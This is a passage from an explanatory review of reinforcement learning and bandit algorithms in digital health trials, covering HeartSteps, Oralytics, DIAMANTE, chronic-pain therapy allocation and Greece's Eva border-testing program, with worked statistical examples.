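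At least 18 users met the criterion in about 20% of the simulated trials, so the total of 18 is weak evidence of personalisation. The direction of the forecasts is more convincing, because no simulated trial had as many as 17 users for whom the program almost always favoured sending, and every one had more than one user for whom it almost never did. The simulated forecasts probably lean against sending because they include the deduction for later burden, which tends to make the forecast negative when a suggestion has no immediate effect.

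For 13 of the 18 users, a pattern as extreme as the one observed hardly ever appeared in the simulations for that user. The other five users' patterns could easily have been due to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether the program had learned to use three facts about a user's situation. For each fact, they simulated trials in which it did not change the effect of a suggestion.

| Fact about the user | Users with a consistent pattern | Compared with 500 simulated trials |
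|---|---|---|
| Whether steps at that time of day had recently varied more than usual | 39 of 60 | More than in any of them |
| Whether the user was at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | More than in any of them |
| How much the user had recently used the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than chance would produce |

The designers had expected recent app use to matter, but the last result gives them reason to measure it differently or drop it. Without the simulations, they might have thought the four users confirmed this expectation.

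The test assumes that a suggestion's effect depends on the user's situation in a fixed way, although the first trial found that the effect declined strongly over time. The excluded users may include people who had lost interest, for whom burden matters most. Even if the app did personalise its suggestions, users may not have walked more than they would have with suggestions sent at a fixed rate. Testing that would require a comparison group whose app did not learn.

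### Messages that recover with rest

The dosage variable treats all suggestions alike. Yonatan Mintz and colleagues developed model-based methods they call ROGUE bandits, short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* describes these as giving each option its own habituation and recovery, so each type of message becomes less effective with use and recovers when the program stops sending it for a while.

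Suppose a walking message adds 60 steps if the user didn't get it the day before, but only 30 if they did. A stretching message always adds the equivalent of 40 steps. Sending the walking message every day soon adds only 30 steps a day, while sending the stretching message every day adds 40. Alternating between them adds an average of 50.

An ordinary bandit could easily miss this. If it tested the walking message for seven days in a row, it would measure an average of 34 and choose stretching. If it tested the walking message once a week, it would measure 60, switch to it permanently and get 30. The program has to learn how quickly each message loses and regains its effect, which requires deliberately varying the gaps between messages.

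Mitra and colleagues have planned a trial that could show whether a long break from motivational messages restores their effect. They intend to randomise daily messages for 58 people with coronary heart disease in months 4 to 6 of an exercise and lifestyle programme, and again in months 10 to 12. If the messages work as well in the second period as in the first, the break may have let people recover from message fatigue. By September 2023, only two people had enrolled.

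### When following advice changes the patient

Whether a person follows a suggestion may matter as much as how many they get. Someone who goes for a walk may find it easier to go again, while someone who ignores the message has only been interrupted. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* calls this *endogenous adherence*, meaning that following advice is both a result of the patient's condition and a cause of changes in it. The model describes a patient's capacity to engage with treatment by a single number, x:

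x(tomorrow) = a · x(today) + b + c · d + random variation

Here a is how much of today's capacity lasts until tomorrow, b is the effect of receiving a recommendation, and c is the effect of following it. The value of d is 1 if the patient follows the recommendation and 0 otherwise. On a day without a recommendation, b and c · d drop out. The chance that the patient follows a recommendation is

1 / (1 + exp(−x − μ))

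where μ measures how easy the recommendation is to follow.

Suppose x is 0, μ is −0.5, b is −0.4 and c is 0.6. The patient has a 38% chance of following today's recommendation. If the patient follows it, x rises to 0.2 and tomorrow's chance is 43%. If not, x falls to −0.4 and tomorrow's chance is 29%. Since the patient is more likely to ignore the recommendation than to follow it, sending one lowers capacity on average, but an easier recommendation could raise it.

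A program can learn these quantities by *forced exploration*, choosing at random on at least a fixed share of days. The study proves that this identifies each patient's parameters, with an error that halves each time the number of days quadruples. But the losses grow in proportion to time, because the program keeps choosing at random even after its estimates are accurate. If 10% of days are random, there are 73 of them in two years and 146 in four.

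The alternative, UCB-BOLD, extends the upper confidence bound rule to several decisions in a row. It plans ahead as if that rule's bonus for uncertainty were a real reward, and revises the plan once it has gathered enough new data. Apart from slowly growing factors, its proven limit on regret grows with the square root of time, so the limit doubles when the number of days quadruples.

These mathematical results assume that patients behave exactly as modelled, and the study's experiments also used simulated patients. The researchers estimated plausible parameters from a micro-randomised trial in which 16 people received hourly prompts at work to stand up or move about, for up to four weeks. In that trial, prompts, especially those to move, seemed to reduce people's capacity to engage, while following them seemed to increase it. The researchers then simulated 100 patients for two years, giving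 each of them at most one recommendation a day, and added an invented motivating message that caused no burden.

The table gives each method's regret as a share of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 16 versions of the experiment.

| Method | Worst-off half of simulated patients | Worst-off 5% |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Two general-purpose learning methods | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.66 to 0.67 |
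| Bandit that ignores later effects | 0.40 | 0.87 |

In typical versions of the experiment, planning ahead made little difference for 30% to 40% of simulated patients, because the bandit or a fixed recommendation was already close to the best possible policy for them. The others benefited from planning, and those for whom the bandit did worst benefited most. An average across all patients would have overstated how well the bandit worked for those patients.

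The simulated patients were generated from the same model that UCB-BOLD assumes, which gave it an advantage. The data behind that model came from hourly prompts, and people may tire and recover differently when they get one recommendation a day. The simulated patients also could not drop out, although the researchers tested a penalty for low engagement as a substitute.

The method also assumes daily data on each patient's capacity, which in practice means asking patients every day. Those questions are a burden too, and the model has no term for them. HeartSteps' designers faced the same problem in their second trial, and *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* explains that they built some of the questions into the intervention itself to make them less tiresome.

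## Oralytics and DIAMANTE: learning from few decisions per person

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its program makes 140 decisions about each person, less than a third as many as in the second HeartSteps trial. Day-to-day variation in brushing times also makes the effect of a prompt hard to detect. The developers therefore pooled everyone's data to train the program. DIAMANTE, a texting programme for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, had a similar shortage of data. Its trial compared messages chosen by a learning algorithm with messages chosen at random.

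### Two decisions a day for ten weeks

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full Oralytics trial, which enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. For 70 days, each person used an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before the person's usual brushing time, morning and evening, the app either sent a prompt or did not. An engineering fault spoiled seven people's data, leaving 72 people and 10,080 decisions to analyse.

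The program used the time of day, how well the person had brushed and how many prompts they had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing quality in seconds, with a deduction for burden when the person had recently received many prompts.

Participants recorded no brushing on 48% of occasions and brushed for an average of 131 seconds on the rest. Each participant's results typically had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, far more than a phone notification is likely to add.

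### One model for everybody

Suppose the app sends a prompt on half of the occasions. With one person's 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt has a standard error of

62 · √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 10.5 seconds

If a prompt really adds 5 seconds, the standard error is twice as large as the effect. With data from all 72 people, it falls to 1.2 seconds.

Pooling adds *bias* (a systematic error for anyone who differs from the average) but reduces *variance* (error due to chance). If the true effects differ between people with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the pooled estimate is typically wrong by about 4 seconds for any one person. An estimate from that person's own data would have a standard error of 33 seconds after one week and 10.5 seconds after the full ten weeks. Even at ten weeks, pooling is more accurate unless the standard deviation between people is more than about 10 seconds.

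As an intermediate option, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) also proposes testing groups of four, the number of people then expected to join each week. The team eventually used a single model for everyone. People joined a few at a time, so later participants started with a policy the program had learned from earlier ones.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues used a simulation to test the decision to pool data. They modeled each of the 72 people from that person's data, then reran the trial 500 times with pooling and 500 times without. Simulated brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. This difference is too large to be due to chance in the simulation, but it is only a third of a second, or 0.5%. At the 25th percentile, which represents people who brush poorly, the results were practically identical, at 43.05 seconds with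 pooling and 43.02 without.

Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. Pooling did no harm on average in the simulation, but the simulation provides little evidence about people who respond badly to prompts. The researchers considered it nonsensical that a prompt could make someone brush less, so they excluded that effect. A person who finds the prompts irritating might well brush less, and a pooled program would be slow to learn that about one individual.

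### Starting from an informed guess

Thompson sampling needs a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each effect, set before the trial produces any data. An *informative* prior is based on earlier data or expert knowledge, so the program has less to learn by trial and error.

The Oralytics team began with brushing records from people who had received no prompts, so they had to ask specialists for plausible effects of a prompt before they could test their designs (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*). They then ran a pilot with ten people in spring 2023 and used its results to set the main trial's prior.

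Consider­ing a morning decision about a person with mid-range values for recent brushing and recent prompts, the prior mean for the effect of a prompt is 0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 17, if the person did not open the app the day before. If the person did open it, the prior mean is 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 58. Ordinary Thompson sampling would start by sending a prompt with a probability of 50% in the first case and 82% in the second. An effect of 53 seconds seems implausibly large and may be largely due to chance in a small pilot, but the large standard deviation allows new data to correct it quickly.

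A prior with a standard deviation of 17 seconds carries about as much information as 50 decisions. A program that learned about each person separately would need nearly four weeks to collect that many, while one that pooled data from five people would need under a week. A good prior therefore matters most when a program pools little data or has few decisions to learn from.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes an app with even fewer decisions per person. The app, LowSalt4Life 2, helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. It can send a notification when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store, which happens two to four times a week. The learning program updates only twice, after two months and after four, partly because each update requires expensive computing. By the first update, it has made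 perhaps 17 to 35 decisions for each person.

With so little data, a standard statistical model can fail to produce a usable estimate. If everyone who got a notification on a holiday opened the app, and nobody else did, the best-fitting effect is infinite. Gonzalez and colleagues use a *weakly informative* prior, which gives implausibly large effects a low probability but otherwise has little influence on the estimate.

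Good prior knowledge can greatly reduce the need for exploration. In simulations for *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, a program that recommends meals and walks reached stable estimates at its first update. But simulations can overstate the value of prior knowledge, because real patients may differ from those who supplied the earlier data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial, ADAPT, with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about half of whom will get learned activity suggestions. In the first week after a baseline period, the app will send suggestions with a fixed probability of 50%, which will provide some data on these patients before learning begins.

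### Weekly updates and smoothed probabilities

Every Sunday morning, the Oralytics program used all the data collected so far to re-estimate the effects of prompts. It then applied the same policy to everyone until the following Sunday.

To decide on a prompt, ordinary Thompson sampling uses the probability that the effect is positive. Oralytics replaced this with a smoother rule. The program takes the plausible values for the effect, converts each into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and averages the results. The curve is

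ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c · exp(−b·x)]^k

where x is a plausible effect, L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest permitted probabilities, and b, c and k set the curve's steepness and shape. As in HeartSteps, the limits keep the program exploring.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) explains the reason for the smoothing. Suppose prompts have no effect. However much data the program collects, its estimate will be slightly above or below zero by chance, and the calculated probability that prompts help is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Without smoothing, two identical trials could end with one program sending prompts on 5% of occasions and the other on 95%, which would make their results hard to compare. With enough data, all the plausible effects are close to zero, and the smoothed curve converts them into nearly the same probability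 of sending a prompt in both trials.

Participants lose a little benefit under the smoothed rule. If a prompt helps slightly, ordinary Thompson sampling would eventually send it almost every time, while the smoothed rule keeps withholding it more often.

### What did the program learn?

Trella and colleagues examined 16 states, made up of every combination of morning or evening, poor or nearly ideal brushing, few or several recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each state, they used the resampling method from the HeartSteps analysis, rerunning the trial 500 times with no effect of a prompt in that state. They highlighted three results:

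| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened the app the day before | What the program seemed to learn | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | On 20% of occasions | No | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | On 45% of occasions | Yes | A prompt does not help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | On 45% of occasions | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

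In the last state, the program's estimate of a prompt's benefit rose over the trial. Simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced much the same curve, so the rise alone doesn't show that prompts helped.

The results for the 16 states are not independent, because the program calculated all of them from the same five numbers, one for each of the four facts about the person and one for the average effect. An error in one number would therefore affect many states. Trella and colleagues also judged the results by comparing graphs and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Still, it makes sense that a prompt would do more for somebody who brushes poorly and has had few prompts than for somebody who already brushes well.

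Everyone in this first trial had the app, so the team planned to start a randomised comparison in spring 2025. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target of 230 adults from three community dental clinics in California. Half will get the app's coaching for 19 weeks, and the other half will use the same toothbrush with ordinary instructions. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial was enrolling by invitation when the entry was last updated in December 2025. The entry lists a start date of January 2026 and expects completion in September 2027. The trial should show whether the whole package works, but it cannot show how much the learning contributes because nobody will get randomly timed prompts.

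### When the software fails

A learning program needs fresh data from toothbrushes, phones and servers every day, and any of these can fail. The Oralytics team therefore wrote *fallback rules*, which the software follows automatically when something goes wrong:

- If a phone does not receive a new schedule of prompts, it follows the last one it received.
- If the program cannot build a schedule, it sends each prompt with a probability of 50%.
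- If data are missing or garbled, the program leaves them out of its next update.

Each morning, the program drew up a new schedule covering the rest of the person's 70 days, so that old schedules would still be usable. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the first day's decisions used current data. Decisions for the next two weeks used the latest brushing figures and assumed that the person had not opened the app, because opening it would have downloaded a new schedule. All later decisions were made at random with equal odds.

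The trial needed all three rules:

| Fault | When | People affected | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning program was unavailable | 16–17 November 2023 and 24–25 January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Phones followed the last schedule received |
| The program could not read its own database | Three days between October 2023 and February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | Coin tosses |
| Data on app use did not arrive | Eight days in November and December 2023 | 1 each day | The update left out the affected data |

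Some data were missing because the program exceeded a limit on requests per minute as more people joined. A test with a handful of users would not have revealed this problem.

The rules did not cover every fault. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The learning program was working, but the central software had not waited long enough for its response and had sent out blank schedules. The team classed this as a "green" problem, the mildest of three levels, because the fault lay outside the learning program and only needed recording for the later analysis. The people affected got no prompts until somebody fixed it. The rules also did not rescue the data of the seven people who had to be left out of the analysis.

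*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble in MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to help 122 young adults use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the learning program's list. As a result, one participant got the decision meant for another, a mix-up that could be fatal in a drug trial.

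Deciding at random whether to send a toothbrushing prompt is a reasonable fallback, since neither choice does any harm and the resulting data are useful for later analysis. A program that dosed insulin or vasopressors would have to fall back on standard care.

### DIAMANTE: learned messages against random ones

In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to three groups for 24 weeks. The control group got only a weekly text asking about their mood. The other two groups also got up to two messages a day, one with feedback on their step count and one meant to motivate them. Software picked these messages at random for one group, while a Thompson sampling program chose the type of message and the time of day for the other.

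Counting "no message" as an option, the program had five kinds of feedback, four kinds of motivation and four time slots, which makes 80 combinations. In 168 days, it could try each combination only about twice per person, so it pooled data from different people, as Oralytics did.

Phones counted the steps. The table shows the trial's estimates, with the final column calculated from the other figures.

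| Group | People analysed | Daily steps at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No daily messages | 57 | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |
| Random messages | 56 | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Learned messages | 55 | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |

The learned group's steps rose by 19%, and its trend differed from that of each other group by a statistically significant amount. However, it finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the random group. Its gain was larger mostly because it started about 500 steps a day lower. That starting gap could easily have arisen by chance, and a group that happens to start low tends to rise without any help. The true benefit of learning probably lies between the difference in gains and the difference in final step counts.

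The statistical model may also have made the result look more certain than it was. It allowed for differences in how much people walked on average, but not for differences in how their walking changed over time. If individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps per day, many people's daily count would rise or fall by more than 1,000 steps over 24 weeks regardless of the intervention. The difference in trend between the learned and control groups, 2.8 steps per day, would then have a standard error of 1.9 and would not be significant.

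Aguilera and colleagues planned to recruit 276 people but recruited only 195, mainly because of the pandemic. They analysed 168, excluding 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, nine who had too little step data, and five whose step counts were implausibly high. They had set the minimum of 28 days of data in advance, so they could not choose a convenient cut-off afterwards. The minimum still excludes people who gave up early, perhaps because the messages annoyed them.

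Among those who remained, the control group was missing an average of 26 days of data, the random group 20 and the learned group 14. Participants used their own phones and had no instructions about when to carry them. Messages about the previous day's steps might lead people to carry their phones more often, which would raise the step count without any extra walking.

The learned group also got more messages. The program sent no feedback on only 6% of days, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and no motivational message on 9%, compared with 24%. Over the trial, this came to roughly 310 messages per person, compared with 262 in the random group. The comparison mixes the effects of better-chosen messages and more messages. Volume alone is not a very convincing explanation, because the random group got hundreds more messages than the control group but gained fewer steps. A trial could separate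 these effects by giving the random group as many messages as the learned group.

Finally, the benefit depended on where people were recruited. Among the 63 from San Francisco's public clinics, daily steps rose by 31% in the group receiving learned messages, a significantly better trend than in the other groups. Among the 105 recruited online, steps rose by 12% in that group, and the differences between groups were not significant. The strongest evidence for the learned messages therefore comes from about 20 people per group.

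### Pills and mood

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial of text messages chosen by reinforcement learning in 60 people with type 2 diabetes. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people took their tablets. Each day, a bandit program chose the content of each person's text, which might stress the medicine's benefits, mention loved ones or report how many days that week the person had taken the medicine.

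Over six months, people whose messages were chosen by the learning algorithm took 74.3% of their doses, and the control group took 67.7%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The unadjusted gain of 6.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 22. Lauffenburger and colleagues had expected a standard deviation in adherence of 12.5 points between people, but it was about 30. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point gain would have taken about 140 people per group instead of 25.

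The control group received only an introductory message and occasional reminders to synchronise the bottle. Lauffenburger and colleagues left out a group with generic texts to give the program the best chance of showing an effect, and they acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of texting.

There is other evidence that the program learned. By the end, the content of the messages accounted for more than 40% of the variation in daily adherence. However, the program chose the content partly based on who the patient was. People took 91% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent adherence, compared with 76% to 81% on days with other kinds of text. These reports may work well, or the program may have mostly sent them to people who were already taking their tablets.

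A much larger trial gave a less encouraging result. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,121 adults to learned messages, random messages or texts that only asked about their mood. After 60 days, symptoms of depression had fallen by 25% across the groups, but depression scores showed no statistically significant differences between them. If everyone had received the learned messages, researchers might have credited the program with the whole improvement.

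### Fixing the learning rule in advance

None of these teams could freely improve its program during a trial. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must be registered in advance, and the registered design for Oralytics included the learning algorithm. *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), the public registry entry for the first trial, appeared ten months before the main trial began.

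The team keeps the learning method fixed. The policy still changes every Sunday, but anyone with the data and the code can work out what it should have been each week. If researchers adjusted the method whenever the results disappointed them, nobody else could repeat the trial or tell which version had produced the benefit. They might also keep adjusting until a lucky result appeared. Fallback rules serve the same purpose by letting the software handle a breakdown without anyone improvising a change.

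A poor design choice fixed at the start lasts for the whole trial. Oralytics timed its prompts by the brushing hours people reported when they joined. According to *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), these fixed times could come to differ from when people actually brushed. The program could learn whether to send a prompt, but not that its timing was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer that changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. A program that updates every week could not work under that rule. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should describe the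 planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, but the product must keep its intended use.

An app that only encourages brushing may not need FDA authorisation, because the agency generally does not enforce its device rules for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. A program that sets insulin doses would need authorisation, and its manufacturer would have to specify in advance which parts of the dosing policy could change, what tests each update must pass, and what the software would do if an update failed.

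## Therapist hours and test kits: exploration that spends scarce resources

A text message costs almost nothing to send, so Oralytics and DIAMANTE could experiment on one person without taking anything from another. But many health services have to explore with therapists' hours or laboratory tests. An hour spent learning about one patient is unavailable to others, and the benefit it would have brought them is its *opportunity cost*. The person who loses that benefit may still be on a waiting list, where the program collects no data.

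### Putting a price on a therapist's time

Suppose a pain clinic gives each patient one session a week, which can be a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call or an automated session. The program chooses among them with an upper confidence bound rule, and its designers can subtract a penalty from each session's score for every minute of therapist time. The figures in the table are invented.

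| Session | Therapist minutes | Estimated benefit | Bonus for uncertainty | Score if time is free | Score at 0.1 points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long call | 45 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Short call | 15 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Automated | 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With no penalty for therapist time, the long call has the highest estimated benefit, and the program explores the short one. With a penalty of 0.1 points per minute, the short call scores highest, and the program explores the automated session. The penalty therefore also affects what the program learns. If it is too high, the program may never collect enough data on long calls to determine whom they help.

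A penalty for using therapist time does not limit the total hours booked. If 40 patients get worse in the same week, the program may book 40 long calls, a total of 30 hours, for a therapist who has only ten. A fixed limit on hours prevents this, but the harm from exploring then depends on which other patients need help.

Suppose the therapist has 150 minutes for ten patients, enough for a short call each. Giving one of them a long call takes another 30 minutes, so two others get automated sessions instead. On the estimates in the table, the first patient gains 0.5 points and the other two lose 2 points each. In a quiet week with unused hours, the same long call would take nothing away from the other patients. A program that puts the same value on therapist time every week would treat the two weeks alike, and would miss the time when experimenting does the least harm to other patients.

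### Ten weeks of therapy for chronic pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain teaches skills such as relaxation, pacing and countering catastrophic thoughts, but few therapists offer it. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) cite a survey in which half of US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities had no psychological service for pain. They planned a trial in which a program would decide each week how much therapist time to give each patient.

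*JAMA Internal Medicine* published the results in 2022. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, 278 veterans with chronic back pain took part, and all received ten weeks of therapy. Therapists offered the comparison group a 45-minute call every week. For the other group, the program chose among a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and an automated session with a recorded message from the therapist.

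The researchers assigned 1.4 patients to the program for every patient in the comparison group, to give the program more data to learn from. It got about 162 patients, compared with 139 under an equal split. The uneven split reduces statistical power only slightly, because it raises the variance of the comparison by about 3%.

Patients reported on their condition in short automated phone calls every day, which supplied the data the program needed for 94% of its decisions. The program's reward combined their step counts with how much pain interfered with their lives, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022). The reward planned in the 2016 protocol used steps alone, so it would not have penalized a treatment that got people walking further but in more pain.

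The planned algorithm, LinUCB, is an upper confidence bound method that uses each patient's circumstances and learns from similar patients. Under the protocol, a panel of experts could also restrict the algorithm's choices. For example, a patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row would get two long calls, regardless of what the algorithm selected.

The main outcome was a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where lower is better. After three months, the program's group scored 0.72 points lower than the comparison group (95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher). The trial was designed to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it met that standard. After six months the gap was 1.24 points, with an interval that just reached zero. By then, disability had improved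 by a clinically meaningful amount in 37% of the program's patients and 19% of the comparison group. Average pain intensity and interference did not differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence that the program's patients did as well is stronger than the evidence that they did better.

The researchers calculated from the mix of sessions that the program used 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute calls would require, or 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. This is equivalent to one long call, six short ones and three automated sessions. The abstract gives a more cautious figure of less than half. Automated sessions also take some staff time, because the protocol required a therapist to review the patient's reports and record two to five minutes of feedback for each session.

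In the program, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, versus 57% in the comparison group. Listening to a recording is easier than keeping a 45-minute appointment, so the difference may be due more to the format than to good choices by the program.

A simpler policy might have done equally well. The trial had no group that followed a fixed schedule, such as one long call and then automated sessions, so it could not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of using sessions that take less therapist time. Later evidence from another trial among veterans, described by ReachMD, makes this a serious possibility. People who followed a self-directed course with weekly recorded feedback reported less interference from pain than those treated by clinicians, a difference of nearly one point at four months that persisted at a year. If recorded feedback suits most patients, a program that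 sends most patients to it will save time without learning much about individuals.

The patients were also mostly men (89%), had an average age of 64, and were all in one health system. Piette and the other researchers acknowledged that they made some design decisions with incomplete information and that different decisions might have changed the results.

### Saving time only when the options tie

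In *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023) describe a related program, PowerED. It served 228 people who had misused prescription opioids and had recently visited an emergency department in pain. Each week for 12 weeks, it chose among a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call from a counsellor.

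PowerED started with equal odds for the three options. When it predicted the same result from a counsellor and a recording, it chose the recording. Unlike a penalty for using counsellor time, this rule never reduces the predicted benefit to save time. But a tiny difference between two uncertain predictions can lead PowerED to use 20 minutes of a counsellor's time.

Counsellors' calls made up 33.5% of sessions in the first five weeks of the study and 16.4% after week 125, which cut counsellors' average time per patient from about seven minutes a week to three. Patients' self-reported risk scores also improved more as the study went on, especially among those at highest risk when they joined. But this analysis left out the trial's comparison group, and recruitment ran from 2018 into the pandemic, so later patients may have differed in ways unrelated to the program. PowerED made only about 17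 decisions a week, and the share of live calls took more than two years to halve.

### Greece's border tests

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with enough COVID-19 tests for about one arriving household in six. The government used a program called Eva to decide whom to test. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports that Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from August until the end of October. Officials set a daily limit on the tests Eva could assign at each one.

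Travellers gave their country, region, age group and gender on a form at least a day before they arrived. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that combining all of these would have produced more than 500,000 types of traveller. Eva therefore started with one type per country and split off a region only when its recent results clearly differed from the rest of the country's.

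Even so, the data were thin. Eva carried out about 5,400 tests a day in the peak season, but only around two in 1,000 were positive. That is about 11 infections a day, spread over some 170 countries. To steady its estimates, Eva pulled each type towards the average:

estimated prevalence = S/(S + n) · average prevalence + n/(S + n) · share of tests that were positive

Here n is the number of recent tests of that type, and S sets the weight of the average, measured in tests. Eva calculated S from the data and discarded results more than 16 days old, because infection rates changed quickly.

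Suppose the average is 0.2% and S is 300. Two invented countries might then look like this:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tests | 3,000 | 50 |
| Positive results | 9 | 0 |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.09% | 0.22% |
| Estimate plus two standard deviations | 0.48% | 0.61% |

A greedy program would test only travellers from country A, so it would have no recent results to reveal a surge of infections in country B. Eva ranked types by an *optimistic Gittins index*, a risk score that rises with both the estimated prevalence and its uncertainty. The last row of the table shows a simpler score of the same kind, which ranks country B first.

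Laboratories took up to two days to return results, which could have made exploration very wasteful. A program that updated its scores only when results arrived would keep country B at the top and might use thousands of tests on its travellers. Eva instead counted each pending test as if it had already come back with the expected result, which leaves the estimated prevalence unchanged but reduces the uncertainty. In the example, country A would move ahead after about 375 tests of travellers from country B, before any new results arrived.

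Some of the officials and scientists involved at first thought it was a waste to test travellers who seemed low-risk. Eva's designers changed their minds with a chart showing the uncertainty range around each country's estimate. A country with few tests had a wide range, and its upper end could be higher than the estimates for countries that everyone considered dangerous.

### How many more infections did Eva find?

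Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infections it would have found, using the same kind of importance weighting as the sepsis researchers. Suppose 10,000 people arrive and there are 2,000 tests. Eva tests 1,500 of the 2,000 travellers from risky countries and finds 15 infections, then tests 500 of the other 8,000 and finds one. Random testing would have reached 20% of each group. Eva tested 75% of the first group, so each of the 15 infections found there counts as 20/75 of an infection, making four in total. It tested 6.25% of the second group, so the one infection found there counts as 20/6.25, or 3.2. Random testing would therefore have found about seven infections, compared with Eva's 16.

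This method works much better here than in sepsis. Each traveller involves a single decision, so there is no long chain of weights to multiply. Eva chose travellers only by their type, which the researchers knew, so there was no hidden confounding. The exploratory tests also helped, because a group that Eva never tested could not have contributed to the estimate.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and random testing would have needed 85% more tests to match it. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people travelled and about 31% of them could be tested, up from 18%. The first tests at a port go to the riskiest travellers and later ones to safer travellers, so targeting matters most when tests are scarce.

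Eva also detected 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections in the peak season as policies that target countries by their published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. This is the more demanding comparison, because those policies also use information about where travellers come from. It supports learning from test results at the border, but it does not show how much exploration contributed. Measuring that would require comparing Eva with a greedy version, which does not explore.

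Greece also used the estimates to decide which high-risk countries' travellers had to show a negative test before they came. Nature Asia reports that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out an estimated 6.7% more infected travellers in the peak season. Few learning programs in health services have reached this scale. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that most studies still relied on simulations or existing data.

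### Patients who return and travellers who do not

Eva did more tests in a day than the pain program made decisions in nearly three years. The pain program had about 162 patients for ten weeks each, so it made at most 1,620 decisions, but nearly every one produced useful information because patients' steps and pain vary from week to week. Most of Eva's tests came back negative and changed its estimates very little.

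The pain program could also correct a mistake with the same person. If an automated session did not help, the patient could have a long call the following week. But an infected traveller whom Eva left untested went on into Greece, where any harm fell on the people they met. Exploratory tests also burdened travellers, since everyone tested had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while waiting for the result.

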